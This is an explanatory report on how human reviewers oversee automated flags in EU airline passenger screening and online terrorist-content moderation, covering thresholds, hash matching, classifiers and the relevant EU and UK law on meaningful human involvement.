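# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI decisions in counterterrorism and content moderation: what it requires and where it fails

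## How automated flags reach a human reviewer

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person examines an automated system's output before anyone acts on it. In counterterrorism and online content moderation, that output is usually a flag marking a person, post or object as a possible threat or rule violation. The reviewer who confirms or rejects the flag is an intelligence analyst, a police officer or a moderator at a social media company. How much a reviewer can do depends heavily on earlier steps, because software has already sorted through a vast number of other items that nobody will look at.

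### Why agencies and platforms automate

The most obvious reason platforms use software to flag content is volume. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells report in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* that users uploaded more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute in 2023. That comes to 720,000 hours a day, and watching all of it once would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Facebook removed more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022, and its software finds roughly 98% of such material before any user reports it.

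Flags also need to reach reviewers quickly. EU rules give a platform one hour to take down terrorist content after a national authority orders its removal, and footage of an attack can spread widely in less time. The harm can last. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), observes that the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman livestreamed, has since inspired numerous other attackers. Border police have a different deadline, since they need to know about a passenger before the plane lands.

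Automation also helps protect moderators from violent and degrading material, which harms those who have to watch it. Software that blocks a known execution video at upload spares someone another viewing. This reason hardly applies to people who read booking data. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) also reports a common belief that people are slow, emotional and biased, while machines are fast and objective. This is the weakest reason for automation, since models can pick up human prejudices from their training data.

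### An air passenger's booking

An airline keeps a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking. It may contain the itinerary, contact details, travel agent, means of payment, seat number and baggage, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the EU's passenger-data system. Passengers, or the people booking for them, supplied this information, and nobody has verified it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive, airlines send the records between 48 and 24 hours before departure to a Passenger Information Unit, a dedicated office in each participating country.

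Software in the unit first compares each record with databases of people and objects the authorities are looking for, such as national watchlists, the Schengen Information System (which European police forces share), and Interpol's register of stolen and lost travel documents.

It can also test the record against preset criteria, even if the passenger's name is not on any list. The criteria are combinations of features that analysts have drawn from investigations and intelligence, such as a last-minute ticket, bought with cash, on a route that drug traffickers favour; a detour longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose; or luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. Analysts may not base the criteria on race, religion, political opinion or other sensitive traits. The EU's Court of Justice ruled out leaving the job to machine learning, partly because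 it might be impossible to understand why an opaque program had produced a given match (Forget, 2025, *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*).

Either operation can produce a hit, or positive match, which a member of the unit's staff must examine individually and confirm or discard. Forget writes that staff in Belgium have 24 hours to do this, and that a "hit" becomes a "match" only once they have validated it. The unit sends confirmed cases one by one to the police, customs or another authority, whose officers decide whether to arrest the passenger, check an identity or take other action. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) adds that the unit may pass on only cases that, after review, give grounds for reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.

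*Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the German federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, reports an intake of 627.9 million records on 176.9 million passengers that year, with frequent flyers counted more than once. The lookup produced 242,427 cases and the preset criteria 4,615. Staff reviewed all of them and passed on 100,406, or about 41%. Most of these, 76,204, concerned alerts on objects rather than wanted people. In 12,819 cases, officers met a passenger and confirmed that he or she was the person named in an alert, and 1,556 of those cases were based on arrest alerts. The government has no finer breakdown of the alerts, so these figures don't show how many cases involved terrorism.

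The predictive part of the German system is small. Preset criteria accounted for under 2% of cases, although the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) records that 83 such patterns were running in October 2025, 53 of them for the Federal Police. The number of hits is also small enough for people to read, which is far from true of any large platform. The unit had 100 filled posts in mid-2026, so if its staff had done nothing but review, each would have faced roughly ten cases per working day.

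### An uploaded video

A video on its way to a large platform can go through a comparable pair of checks, a lookup and a prediction.

In hash matching, software converts a file into a string of data, called a hash, and searches for it in a database of hashes of material that people have already identified as terrorist. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing the colour of a single pixel changes the whole string. Platforms therefore tend to use perceptual hashes, which capture the main visual patterns in a file, so that videos that look alike have similar hashes. Engineers have to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. Companies can share hashes without handing over users' personal data, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, maintains a common database for this.

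The Christchurch video shows the reach and limits of hash matching. The live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, but in the 24 hours after the attack Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed a further 300,000 that had got through. Matching thus stopped about four in five of these copies, and Facebook had to find the rest by other means. More than 800 visually distinct versions circulated, some made by people who kept re-editing the footage to evade detection. Matching also does not account for context, since a clip has the same hash in a propaganda channel as in a journalist's report about that channel.

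New footage has no entry in any database, so platforms use a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category such as terrorist content. Engineers train the model on a large set of examples labelled by human annotators. Macdonald and colleagues cite Facebook's 2018 description of how it handled posts that might signal support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. Facebook automatically removed posts with very high scores, sent other high-scoring posts to moderators in order of priority, and left the rest up.

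Very few videos get as much human review as one that Vargas Penagos describes. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be hanged, and a news outlet posted the speech on Facebook. Automated systems at Meta, Facebook's owner, flagged the video 45 times. Two moderators disagreed about whether it broke the rules on incitement, and a panel of in-house experts concluded that it did not. Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-external body that hears selected cases, upheld that conclusion.

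### Thresholds, and the errors no reviewer sees

Two cut-offs on the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, determine whether a moderator sees an item. If the item scores at or above the upper cut-off, the software removes it. If it scores below the upper cut-off but at or above the lower one, it joins the moderator's queue. If it scores below the lower cut-off, it stays up without human review.

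Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives a million videos in a day and sets the upper cut-off *u* at 0.95 and the lower cut-off *l* at 0.70. Two thousand videos score at or above *u*, and 8,000 fall between the two cut-offs, so moderators see 0.8% of the day's uploads. If the company lowers *u* to 0.90 and 3,000 of the queued videos score above it, the queue shrinks to 5,000. Moderators no longer decide those 3,000 cases, although neither the model nor the rules about terrorist content have changed.

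A false positive is a harmless person or lawful post that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a real case that it misses. Lowering *l* catches more real cases but also adds more harmless ones to the queue. Moderators can correct only the false positives that reach the queue. For example, the system immediately removes a lawful news report that scores 0.97, and its owner has to appeal. A recruitment video that scores 0.40 stays up unless a user reports it.

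Platforms can defend sending the middle band to people because the model's confidence is lowest there. Vargas Penagos cites a 2020 European Commission impact assessment that describes moderators taking the cases in which the system's confidence is low. The assessment also reports that erroneous removals and user appeals rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms had fewer moderators at work and relied more on automation. This is decent evidence that moderators had been preventing mistakes, though it doesn't show how many. Meta reports that it does most of its moderation automatically and prioritizes content by factors such as severity, virality and likelihood of a violation. If a queue grows faster than moderators can clear it, this ranking acts as another threshold, because items at the bottom may wait indefinitely.

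Passenger screening in Germany in 2025 produced about one case for every 700 passengers. The screening unit's staff had no occasion to look at the rest, including anyone dangerous who was on no list and fitted no pattern. False positives take two forms. A record may match an alert because two people share a name, and a careful identity check will expose the mistake. Or a record may fit a preset criterion although the passenger is harmless, such as someone who bought a late ticket with cash. Checking the match again will not expose this second kind of error, because the software worked as designed.

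### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, distinguish three arrangements that people often group under the term "human in the loop". With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. With a human on the loop, people take part in the design and then monitor the system as it runs. Vargas Penagos illustrates these two with weapons. In the first, the weapon searches for targets and a human decides which ones to engage. In the second, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a human monitors it and can stop it. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social, legal and ethical effects, decides when and how to use it, and can override it. The group did not rank the three arrangements, and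 considered the choice to depend on factors such as the area of application and the level of risk.

In passenger screening, a human reviews every hit, as the law requires. (The next section covers what makes such a review count as a real decision.) The unit, the police and other authorities must also set the preset criteria and review them regularly, a duty closer to human-in-command oversight. No one in the unit reviews passengers without a hit.

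The video process involves up to three forms of human oversight. A moderator reviewing the queue is in the loop. Automatic removal above the upper cut-off, like a hash block at upload, is at best human-on-the-loop, and only if somebody monitors the error rates and can switch the tool off. The managers who choose the cut-offs are in command, and their choice determines how many decisions fall under each of the other two forms. A company's statement that humans review its terrorism removals may therefore be true only of removals in the middle band of scores.

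People also shape outcomes before a decision is made. Annotators label the examples used to train classifiers, and Meta also adds moderators' labels to its training data. Other staff add files to the hash database. Macdonald and colleagues, citing the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, note that most of what platforms identify automatically consists of copies of items a moderator has already reviewed. A hash match therefore applies an earlier human judgement, including any mistake in it, to a new upload. In much the same way, an officer's decision to put a name on a watchlist affects every later booking in that name.

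People can appeal after a decision, which matters most for removals that no moderator saw. Passengers have a right to go to court, and the European Data Protection Board stresses that they need enough information about how the criteria work to decide whether to do so. But people can only challenge a decision if they know something has happened. Users will usually notice that their video is gone, but in 2,549 of the German cases in 2025, the authorities placed travellers under police observation or checked them covertly, and presumably never meant them to find out.

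## When human involvement counts as a human decision

An officer who confirms every hit without opening the passenger's record is a human in the loop, because he could have intervened each time, but he may not have made a decision. The distinction matters because several laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and an agency or platform can avoid those restrictions by showing that a person made the decision.

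### Four conditions for a meaningful review

A human review is meaningful only if the reviewer could realistically reach a different result from the machine's. She needs enough authority that if she rejects a flag, the post stays up or the passenger goes through. She needs information, meaning the evidence behind the flag and its context as well as the score. She also needs competence, which for a suspected recruitment video might mean knowing the language, the platform's rules and some of the mistakes the classifier tends to make. And she needs enough time to apply that knowledge to the evidence. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give nearly the same list ("power, information, judgment, and time") as the conditions for fairly holding a person responsible for the final decision.

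Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing to meet another. A moderator who can't understand the language of a speech has little to rely on except the score, even if she has an hour to review the video and full authority to leave it up.

Rubber-stamping is approval without examination. Some legal scholars call it quasi-automation, because the human has only nominal control. It often happens because one of the four conditions is missing, but a reviewer can also rubber-stamp when all four are met, out of boredom or trust in the software. An organisation that wants to prove its staff make the decisions therefore has to show that they were able to disagree and that they examined the cases. Job descriptions and training records only help show that they were able to disagree.

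### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely specify what they want that person to achieve, so nobody can tell whether the arrangement works. They identify nine possible purposes, several of which have little to do with accuracy.

The most obvious purpose of human involvement is correcting errors, which requires all four conditions. Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rough measure of how much reviewers can help. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't isolate the reviewers' contribution, and 44% is still far too high an error rate for fraud accusations.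 Correcting errors also includes clearing harmless passengers who fit a preset criterion.

A person may instead be there to stop the system in an emergency. She needs a working switch and figures for the whole system that would show problems such as a sudden jump in removals, but she doesn't need to study the evidence in any single case.

Accountability requires someone who can answer for the outcome, and holding that person responsible is fair only if they had real control over it. Otherwise they become what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for other people's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system let crew members transfer steering control between stations without realising it, and showed the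 transfer in text too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers.

Some European lawyers argue that leaving serious decisions about people to machines violates human dignity, however accurate the machines are, because it treats a person as a bundle of data. If a human reviewer's mere presence answers that objection, the reviewer's competence hardly matters. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more acceptable, in which the human helps by considering individual circumstances or giving the person a chance to object. A covert check on a traveller gives the traveller no such chance.

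Reviewers need the least skill when their role is to add friction. If someone must open each hit before a police unit can act on it, the unit can act on only as many hits as its staff can open, even if the reviewers are mediocre.

The remaining purposes are giving reasons for decisions, linking the system to its users, preserving jobs, and serving as a "stand-in", a visible sign that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, but they don't try to count them. According to Vargas Penagos, the legal scholars Griffin and Stallman think the most important purposes for online platforms are improving the system and giving users reasons they can understand. They doubt that moderation jobs do much for dignity or employment, given the poor working conditions.

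### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use sensitive data such as religion or political opinion, as terrorism screening easily can. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

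The Article 29 Working Party, which preceded the European Data Protection Board, advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, it seems a company could get around the word "solely" by putting a clerk at the end of the process and calling the decision human.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a subtler way to avoid the rules on automated decisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. One lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data the agency held on her, it told her the score and broadly described its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added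 that its customers made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the score plays a "determining role" in the outcome, no matter who signs the refusal. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's reading, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from the agency, because the agency had made no decision, and the bank could not have given her one, because it generally doesn't know how the score works. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

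The same reasoning could apply beyond credit. Suppose a company scores social media accounts for extremism and sells the scores to platforms, which suspend nearly every account above 0.9. The company could hardly claim that it only gives advice. But the Court relied on the German court's account of what banks do, didn't set a percentage at which a score becomes determining, and didn't say what kind of human review would have been enough.

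The GDPR covers platforms but not most counterterrorism work. Police forces come under a separate directive, (EU) 2016/680, whose Article 11 contains a similar ban. The national-security work of intelligence agencies is largely outside EU data-protection law.

### Complaints, terrorist content and removals without a human

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online platforms, allows software to remove a post without a human looking at it. The platform must disclose its use of automation and give the user reasons for the removal. The user has six months to complain free of charge. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

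"Supervision" in the DSA could mean that a trained moderator reads each complaint, or that a manager oversees software that handles most of them. The EU's Copyright Directive is clearer, because it requires human review of decisions to block or remove uploads when users complain. Griffin and Stallman prefer to read the DSA as requiring systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff, who would also improve the software, rather than large numbers of reviewers.

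The Terrorist Content Regulation is stricter. Article 5 requires platforms exposed to terrorist content to take measures against it. They don't have to use automated tools, but if they do, they must provide effective safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing lawful material. Vargas Penagos concludes that human oversight is compulsory when automated tools flag content as terrorist. However, the duty applies to the use of the tool, and the text doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each removal. A platform could argue that checking samples of its hash matches is enough, but that argument would be much weaker for new footage flagged by a classifier. One-hour removal orders differ because an official at the national authority makes the decision and the platform carries it out.

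Vargas Penagos accepts that EU law doesn't require a human to review every removal. He argues that moderation decisions fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, since posts are personal data and removing them affects a user's contract with the platform. But the DSA supplies the legal authorisation that Article 22 allows, so users are entitled to suitable safeguards, which don't necessarily include human review each time. Having people review everything would take so much money and labour that it could defeat the purpose of automating, and he sees no reason to limit software to sorting cases for people when a case is uncontroversial or the tool performs well. He also thinks that what counts as diligent moderation should vary with a platform's size and type. One scheme he favours is what Lai and colleagues call conditional delegation, in which people identify in advance the kinds of cases where they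 trust the model. The model decides those, and the rest go to a person or another model.

This is persuasive for an exact copy of a known execution video, but less so for new material. The platform decides which cases are uncontroversial, and its mistakes harm users, who have to notice the removal and complain. The European Media Freedom Act partly addresses this objection for news outlets. A very large platform must normally give an outlet reasons and 24 hours to reply before suspending its account or restricting its content for breaking the platform's terms.

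### The AI Act, from 2027

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities from it.

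None of this is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement, as the National Law Review points out. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A police force could therefore buy a high-risk system today and run it unchanged for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

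Content moderation is not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The European Parliament tried to add social media recommender systems, a related technology, but the final agreement left them out. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a police force and an intelligence service ran the same software, Article 14 could apply to the police but not to the intelligence service.

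### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

UK law now states explicitly that human involvement must be "meaningful" to count, which EU law leaves to interpretation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards. A company whose reviewers only rubber-stamp decisions may have made an unlawful decision in the EU, but in the UK it may only owe the person the safeguards, unless the decision uses sensitive data, which is still subject to tighter restrictions. Police and intelligence services process data under other parts of UK law.

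Draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what makes human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) "meaningful". The reviewer should consider the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Every decision about a person needs this review, so occasional spot checks don't count. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. The guidance covers authority, information and competence well. Reviewers also need time to meet these requirements, but the guidance covers when a review takes place in much more detail than how long the reviewer gets.

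The ICO doesn't treat every automatic act as a decision. A payment terminal that rejects certain cards, for example, is applying a rule that someone at the shop has already set. An exact hash match somewhat resembles this, since a person has already judged the file. A perceptual match resembles it less, because the software has to measure similarity, and a classifier's score doesn't resemble it at all. Ranking can also amount to a decision. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO describes a hospital whose software sorts patients by predicted urgency, and classes this as automated decision-making if nobody meaningfully reviews the result. If a platform let software order its appeals and some users stayed suspended for weeks as a result, it would have trouble describing the delay as a human decision.

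These criteria may change. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still referred to its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful". In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that UK and EU law focus on certain arrangements that may not achieve their aims, and that failures are often outside the human's control. If so, under a stricter definition organisations could document human involvement better and still blame reviewers for failures they could not control.

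### Three hard cases

A reviewer who approves 990 of 1,000 flags has made no mistakes if those 990 were correct and the other ten were wrong. If only 600 of the 1,000 were correct, she approved at least 390 wrong ones. Her agreement rate is 99% in both cases, so it can't show whether she was rubber-stamping. Someone would have to check a sample of the flags independently. Rejections are more informative. Staff at the German passenger unit passed on only about 41% of the cases they reviewed in 2025, so they were clearly not approving everything, though they may still have made mistakes.

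The SCHUFA ruling makes this case harder, because the banks there followed low scores "in almost all cases" and the Court treated the score as the decision. A reviewer who agrees with the system 99% of the time is arguably in the same position. She may differ from a bank that refuses a loan because the score is low, however, if she watches the whole video and reaches the same view on her own. Outsiders can't easily tell whether she relied on the score or merely agreed with it, and she may not be able to either if she saw the score first. A platform with such a high agreement rate should expect to have to produce records of what its reviewers examined.

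Suppose software removes a post and a competent moderator reviews it the next day. Under the ICO's draft guidance the removal was automated, because human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision. A provisional removal may still count as a significant decision, since the ICO considers that even an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud can be one. The moderator makes a human decision only about whether to restore the post. Under the DSA this sequence can be lawful. Whether it is good enough depends on how much harm a day's delay does. The delay does little harm if the post is a holiday video, but a report from the scene of an attack may lose most of its value; the European Court of Human Rights has called news "a perishable commodity". If a passenger is wrongly arrested, a later review can't undo the day in detention. The CJEU's separate judgment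 on passenger data, which the next section covers, requires individual review before the unit passes on a hit.

The last case is an expert on extremist groups who examines each flag thoroughly but can only advise. She has information, competence and time, but no authority, so her involvement alone doesn't make the decision human. If her manager reads her advice and is prepared to act on it, he can make a meaningful decision with her help, because one person doesn't have to meet all four conditions alone. If he reads only the score, her work changes nothing. What happens in practice matters more than formal titles, as SCHUFA found when it described its scores as mere information for lenders.

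## What the reviewer must check

With authority, information, competence and time, a reviewer can disagree with a flag, but she also has to know what to check. For flagged airline passengers, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *Ligue des droits humains* sets out the most precise legal requirements. Moderators have to work out most of what to check from the legal definition of terrorist content.

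### The review duties in *Ligue des droits humains*

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law implementing the PNR Directive. The court referred ten questions to the CJEU, which upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Human review was central to that result because the software had produced a "fairly substantial" number of false positives in 2018 and 2019. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the system's suitability for its purpose "depends essentially on the proper functioning" of the checks that staff make afterwards. Staff who approve hits without properly checking them therefore weaken the legal case for screening every passenger.

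In the directive itself, the European Parliament and Council required little more than individual review "by non-automated means", to verify whether the police or another authority needs to act. The Court turned this into a set of duties, which a reviewer could treat as five questions:

1. Does the hit really concern someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime?
2. Do the facts support a reasonable suspicion?
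3. Does the suspected offence have an objective link with air travel?
4. Could the result be discriminatory?
5. Does the file show what she examined, so that others can verify that the review was lawful?

If the reviewer finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or has reason to think the result is discriminatory, the unit must not pass the case on.

The Court didn't specify how much evidence makes a suspicion reasonable. The European Data Protection Board is more concrete about the offence's link with air travel. That link must rest on facts and evidence, not on a police officer's "purely subjective expectation". It is direct if the offence targets aircraft or takes place during or through a flight, and indirect if, for example, someone flies to prepare an attack or escape prosecution. The Board wants analysts to establish the link before they run the software, and the reviewer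 to check it again. The reviewer must also exclude ordinary crime, and can't rely on the maximum sentence alone to decide whether an offence is serious enough.

The Court requires preset criteria to take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. A ticket bought the night before departure looks less suspicious if the airline had just cancelled the passenger's earlier flight. This requirement applies to the people who write the criteria, but a reviewer can hardly judge whether a suspicion is reasonable by looking only for incriminating details.

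Discrimination is harder to detect from a single file. The Court's ban covers criteria that are neutral in wording but put people of a particular religion or ethnic origin at a disadvantage. A rule might, for example, flag one-way tickets from certain small travel agencies whose customers mostly belong to one ethnic minority. Each flagged record fits the rule, so a reviewer who opens them one at a time may see nothing wrong. Somebody has to look at the hits together to find the pattern. The directive prohibits units from processing data that reveal ethnicity or religion, which protects passengers but makes such a pattern harder to measure.

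The Court also wants reviewers to decide similar cases alike. Governments must lay down clear and precise rules for them, and each unit must set objective review criteria. This conflicts somewhat with the reason for using a person. Without criteria, a passenger's treatment would depend on who was on duty, but if the criteria were so rigid that staff only ticked boxes, the review would in effect be a second automated check, slower than the first.

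Police may not take a decision that significantly affects a passenger solely because of the automated result, and they must give preference to the reviewer when the reviewer and the software disagree. The passenger has a right to know how both the screening criteria and the review criteria work, though the authorities need not show him the screening criteria themselves at that stage. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, so a note that reads "hit confirmed" would be of little use.

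A mistaken confirmation can also lead a unit to keep a passenger's data for longer. Units may keep everyone's data for up to six months, but the Court gave a verified match as an example of evidence that can justify keeping a passenger's data beyond that, up to the directive's limit of five years.

It is unclear how many units work this way. In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board found that some countries had begun to adapt but there was still "a substantial lack of implementation efforts".

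### Criteria that change by themselves

A reviewer can check a match against a preset criterion only if she knows what the criterion is. If a rule flags tickets bought late and with cash for a certain route, she can see why a record fits and look for an innocent explanation. But if the software adjusts its own weights overnight so that luggage counts for more than the booking date, her guidance no longer explains the new matches.

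The CJEU ruled out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It reasoned that such systems could make the individual review pointless and deprive passengers of an effective way to challenge a discriminatory result in court.

This wording leaves room for argument about a model that engineers train once, freeze and submit to analysts for approval, because a frozen model doesn't modify itself. But it could still be too opaque for anyone to explain a particular hit, and the Court's concern about opacity applies whether or not its weights change. At a minimum, a unit that wanted to use one would need to show reviewers which features produced each hit.

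The judgment concerns passenger data, so it doesn't stop platforms from using machine learning to score posts. A moderator may therefore start with a score, such as 0.91, and no explanation, and have to find reasons of her own.

### The legal definition of terrorist content

The Terrorist Content Regulation, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), defines terrorist content as material that does at least one of the following:

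- incites terrorist offences, directly or indirectly (for example by glorifying attacks), and so causes a danger that someone may commit one;
- solicits a person or group to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence;
- solicits a person or group to take part in the activities of a terrorist group;
- gives instruction in weapons or other methods for the purpose of committing a terrorist offence;
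- threatens to commit a terrorist offence.

Macdonald and colleagues arrange the definition as a sequence of tests. The moderator first asks whether the post incites, solicits, threatens or instructs. She then asks whether the act in question would be a terrorist offence. It must be an intentional act of a listed kind, such as killing or hostage-taking, that is a crime under national law and may seriously damage a country or an international organisation. Its aim must also be to seriously intimidate a population, unduly compel a government or international organisation to do something, or seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. A post that urges people to smash a shop window after a football match fails this test. For recruitment, she asks whether the organisation is a terrorist group, meaning more than two people who act together over a period of time to commit such offences.

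Last, the reviewer checks whether an exemption applies. Material disseminated to the public for education, journalism, art, research, or preventing or countering terrorism is not terrorist content. This includes polemical or controversial views expressed in public debate. The regulation requires an assessment of the "true purpose" of the dissemination, so a recruiter can't make a video exempt by labelling it "news". Journalism remains exempt even when its images are graphic.

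The list does not include displaying a flag. If the EU has designated the group that made a video as terrorist, that is "an important factor" under the regulation's preamble, but it does not by itself make the video terrorist content. Under the preamble, authorities and platforms should also consider the wording, the context and the potential for harm.

An authority that orders a removal must explain in sufficient detail why the content is terrorist and specify which type of terrorist content it is. Platform moderators usually apply their platform's terms of service instead. *Blurred Boundaries*, a study for the Dutch government by Van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues (2025), cites research on the moderation decisions that platforms had reported to an EU database by November 2023. Platforms based 99.8% of these decisions on their own terms of service and only 0.2% on illegality. The figures cover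 every kind of content, and more than half the decisions came from Google Shopping, so they are weak evidence about terrorism in particular. But they show why a moderator should record which rule she is applying. A post may break a platform's rules on violent imagery without being terrorist content, and a user who wants to appeal needs to know which accusation to answer.

The hardest word to apply in the definition is "glorifying". FRA interviewed 62 practitioners and other experts and found that authorities struggled to separate glorification from lawful but radical opinion. Authorities also had little experience yet with the exemptions for journalism, art and research, and some interviewees worried about the effect on reporting on conflicts that involve terrorist groups. FRA suggests that the Commission reconsider the term. However, Ecorys (2026), a consultancy, evaluated the Dutch law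 implementing the regulation and found no evidence of systematic rights violations or excessive removal of lawful content. These findings can both be true, because FRA also found that authorities generally try to target clear cases, and a vague definition does less harm if officials avoid borderline ones. The wording may change, since the European Commission announced a revision of the regulation in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026).

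### Speaker, audience, dialect and stance

Four practical questions follow from the definition, and a moderator can rarely answer all of them from the images alone.

The reviewer needs to know who is speaking. A statement by a listed group differs from the same statement in a historian's lecture. According to the regulation's preamble, decision-makers should take journalistic standards into account when the uploader has editorial responsibility, as a newspaper does. The person who posts a video often didn't make it, so the reviewer may have to identify two speakers.

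The reviewer must consider the post's audience, because solicitation has to be directed at someone. Macdonald and colleagues read the phrase "a person or a group of persons" as suggesting that the post must address specific people. "Brothers in this city, you know where to find us" comes closer to meeting that requirement than a general remark that the cause is just. For incitement, she must also consider whether the post creates a danger that someone will act, which depends partly on who is likely to see it.

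The meaning of a post can depend on its dialect. A moderator who knows only the standard form of a language may miss local slang or irony, or mistake a conventional expression of grief for praise. Macdonald and colleagues list variation in dialect among the weaknesses of automated classifiers, but a moderator from a different region can have the same weakness. A platform that assigns posts by language alone may therefore send them to moderators who are not competent to judge them.

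Finally, the reviewer has to decide whether the post endorses, reports or condemns what it shows. The same execution footage can appear in a recruitment video, a news bulletin and a campaign against the killers. She can usually tell these apart by the tone, caption and surrounding posts. An attack video posted without comment is harder to interpret, because the person who posted it may admire the attack or may be trying to document a crime.

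### What a literal reading misses

Some people word their posts so that the literal meaning is harmless. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, calls such posts implicit extremist content if they convey a harmful message through coded language, irony, humour or cultural references. It describes misspelled words, emojis that only insiders understand, and misleading cover images on videos.

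One of ICCT's examples is an AI-generated Dutch song whose title means "We say no, no, no to an asylum seekers' centre". Taken literally, the title is an opinion about a government policy. ICCT also finds racist caricatures in the song and references to the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with migrants. Spotify kept the song in its charts because the references were too indirect to explicitly break its rules.

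A moderator who missed those references would misunderstand the song, but the references alone don't mean she should remove it. Removing it as terrorist content would be a mistake unless it also met the legal definition, which protects controversial views in public debate.

In *Executive Summary*, Van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues (2025) describe a trial codebook they wrote to make this kind of reading systematic. It has five groups of indicators for implicit extremist content: concealed meaning, ties to extremist groups, distorted references to history or current events, subtle prompts to act, and presumed intent to cause harm. One indicator was not enough, so coders had to look for a combination, then ask whether the post was satire, art, or a legitimate contribution to public debate or commemoration of history.

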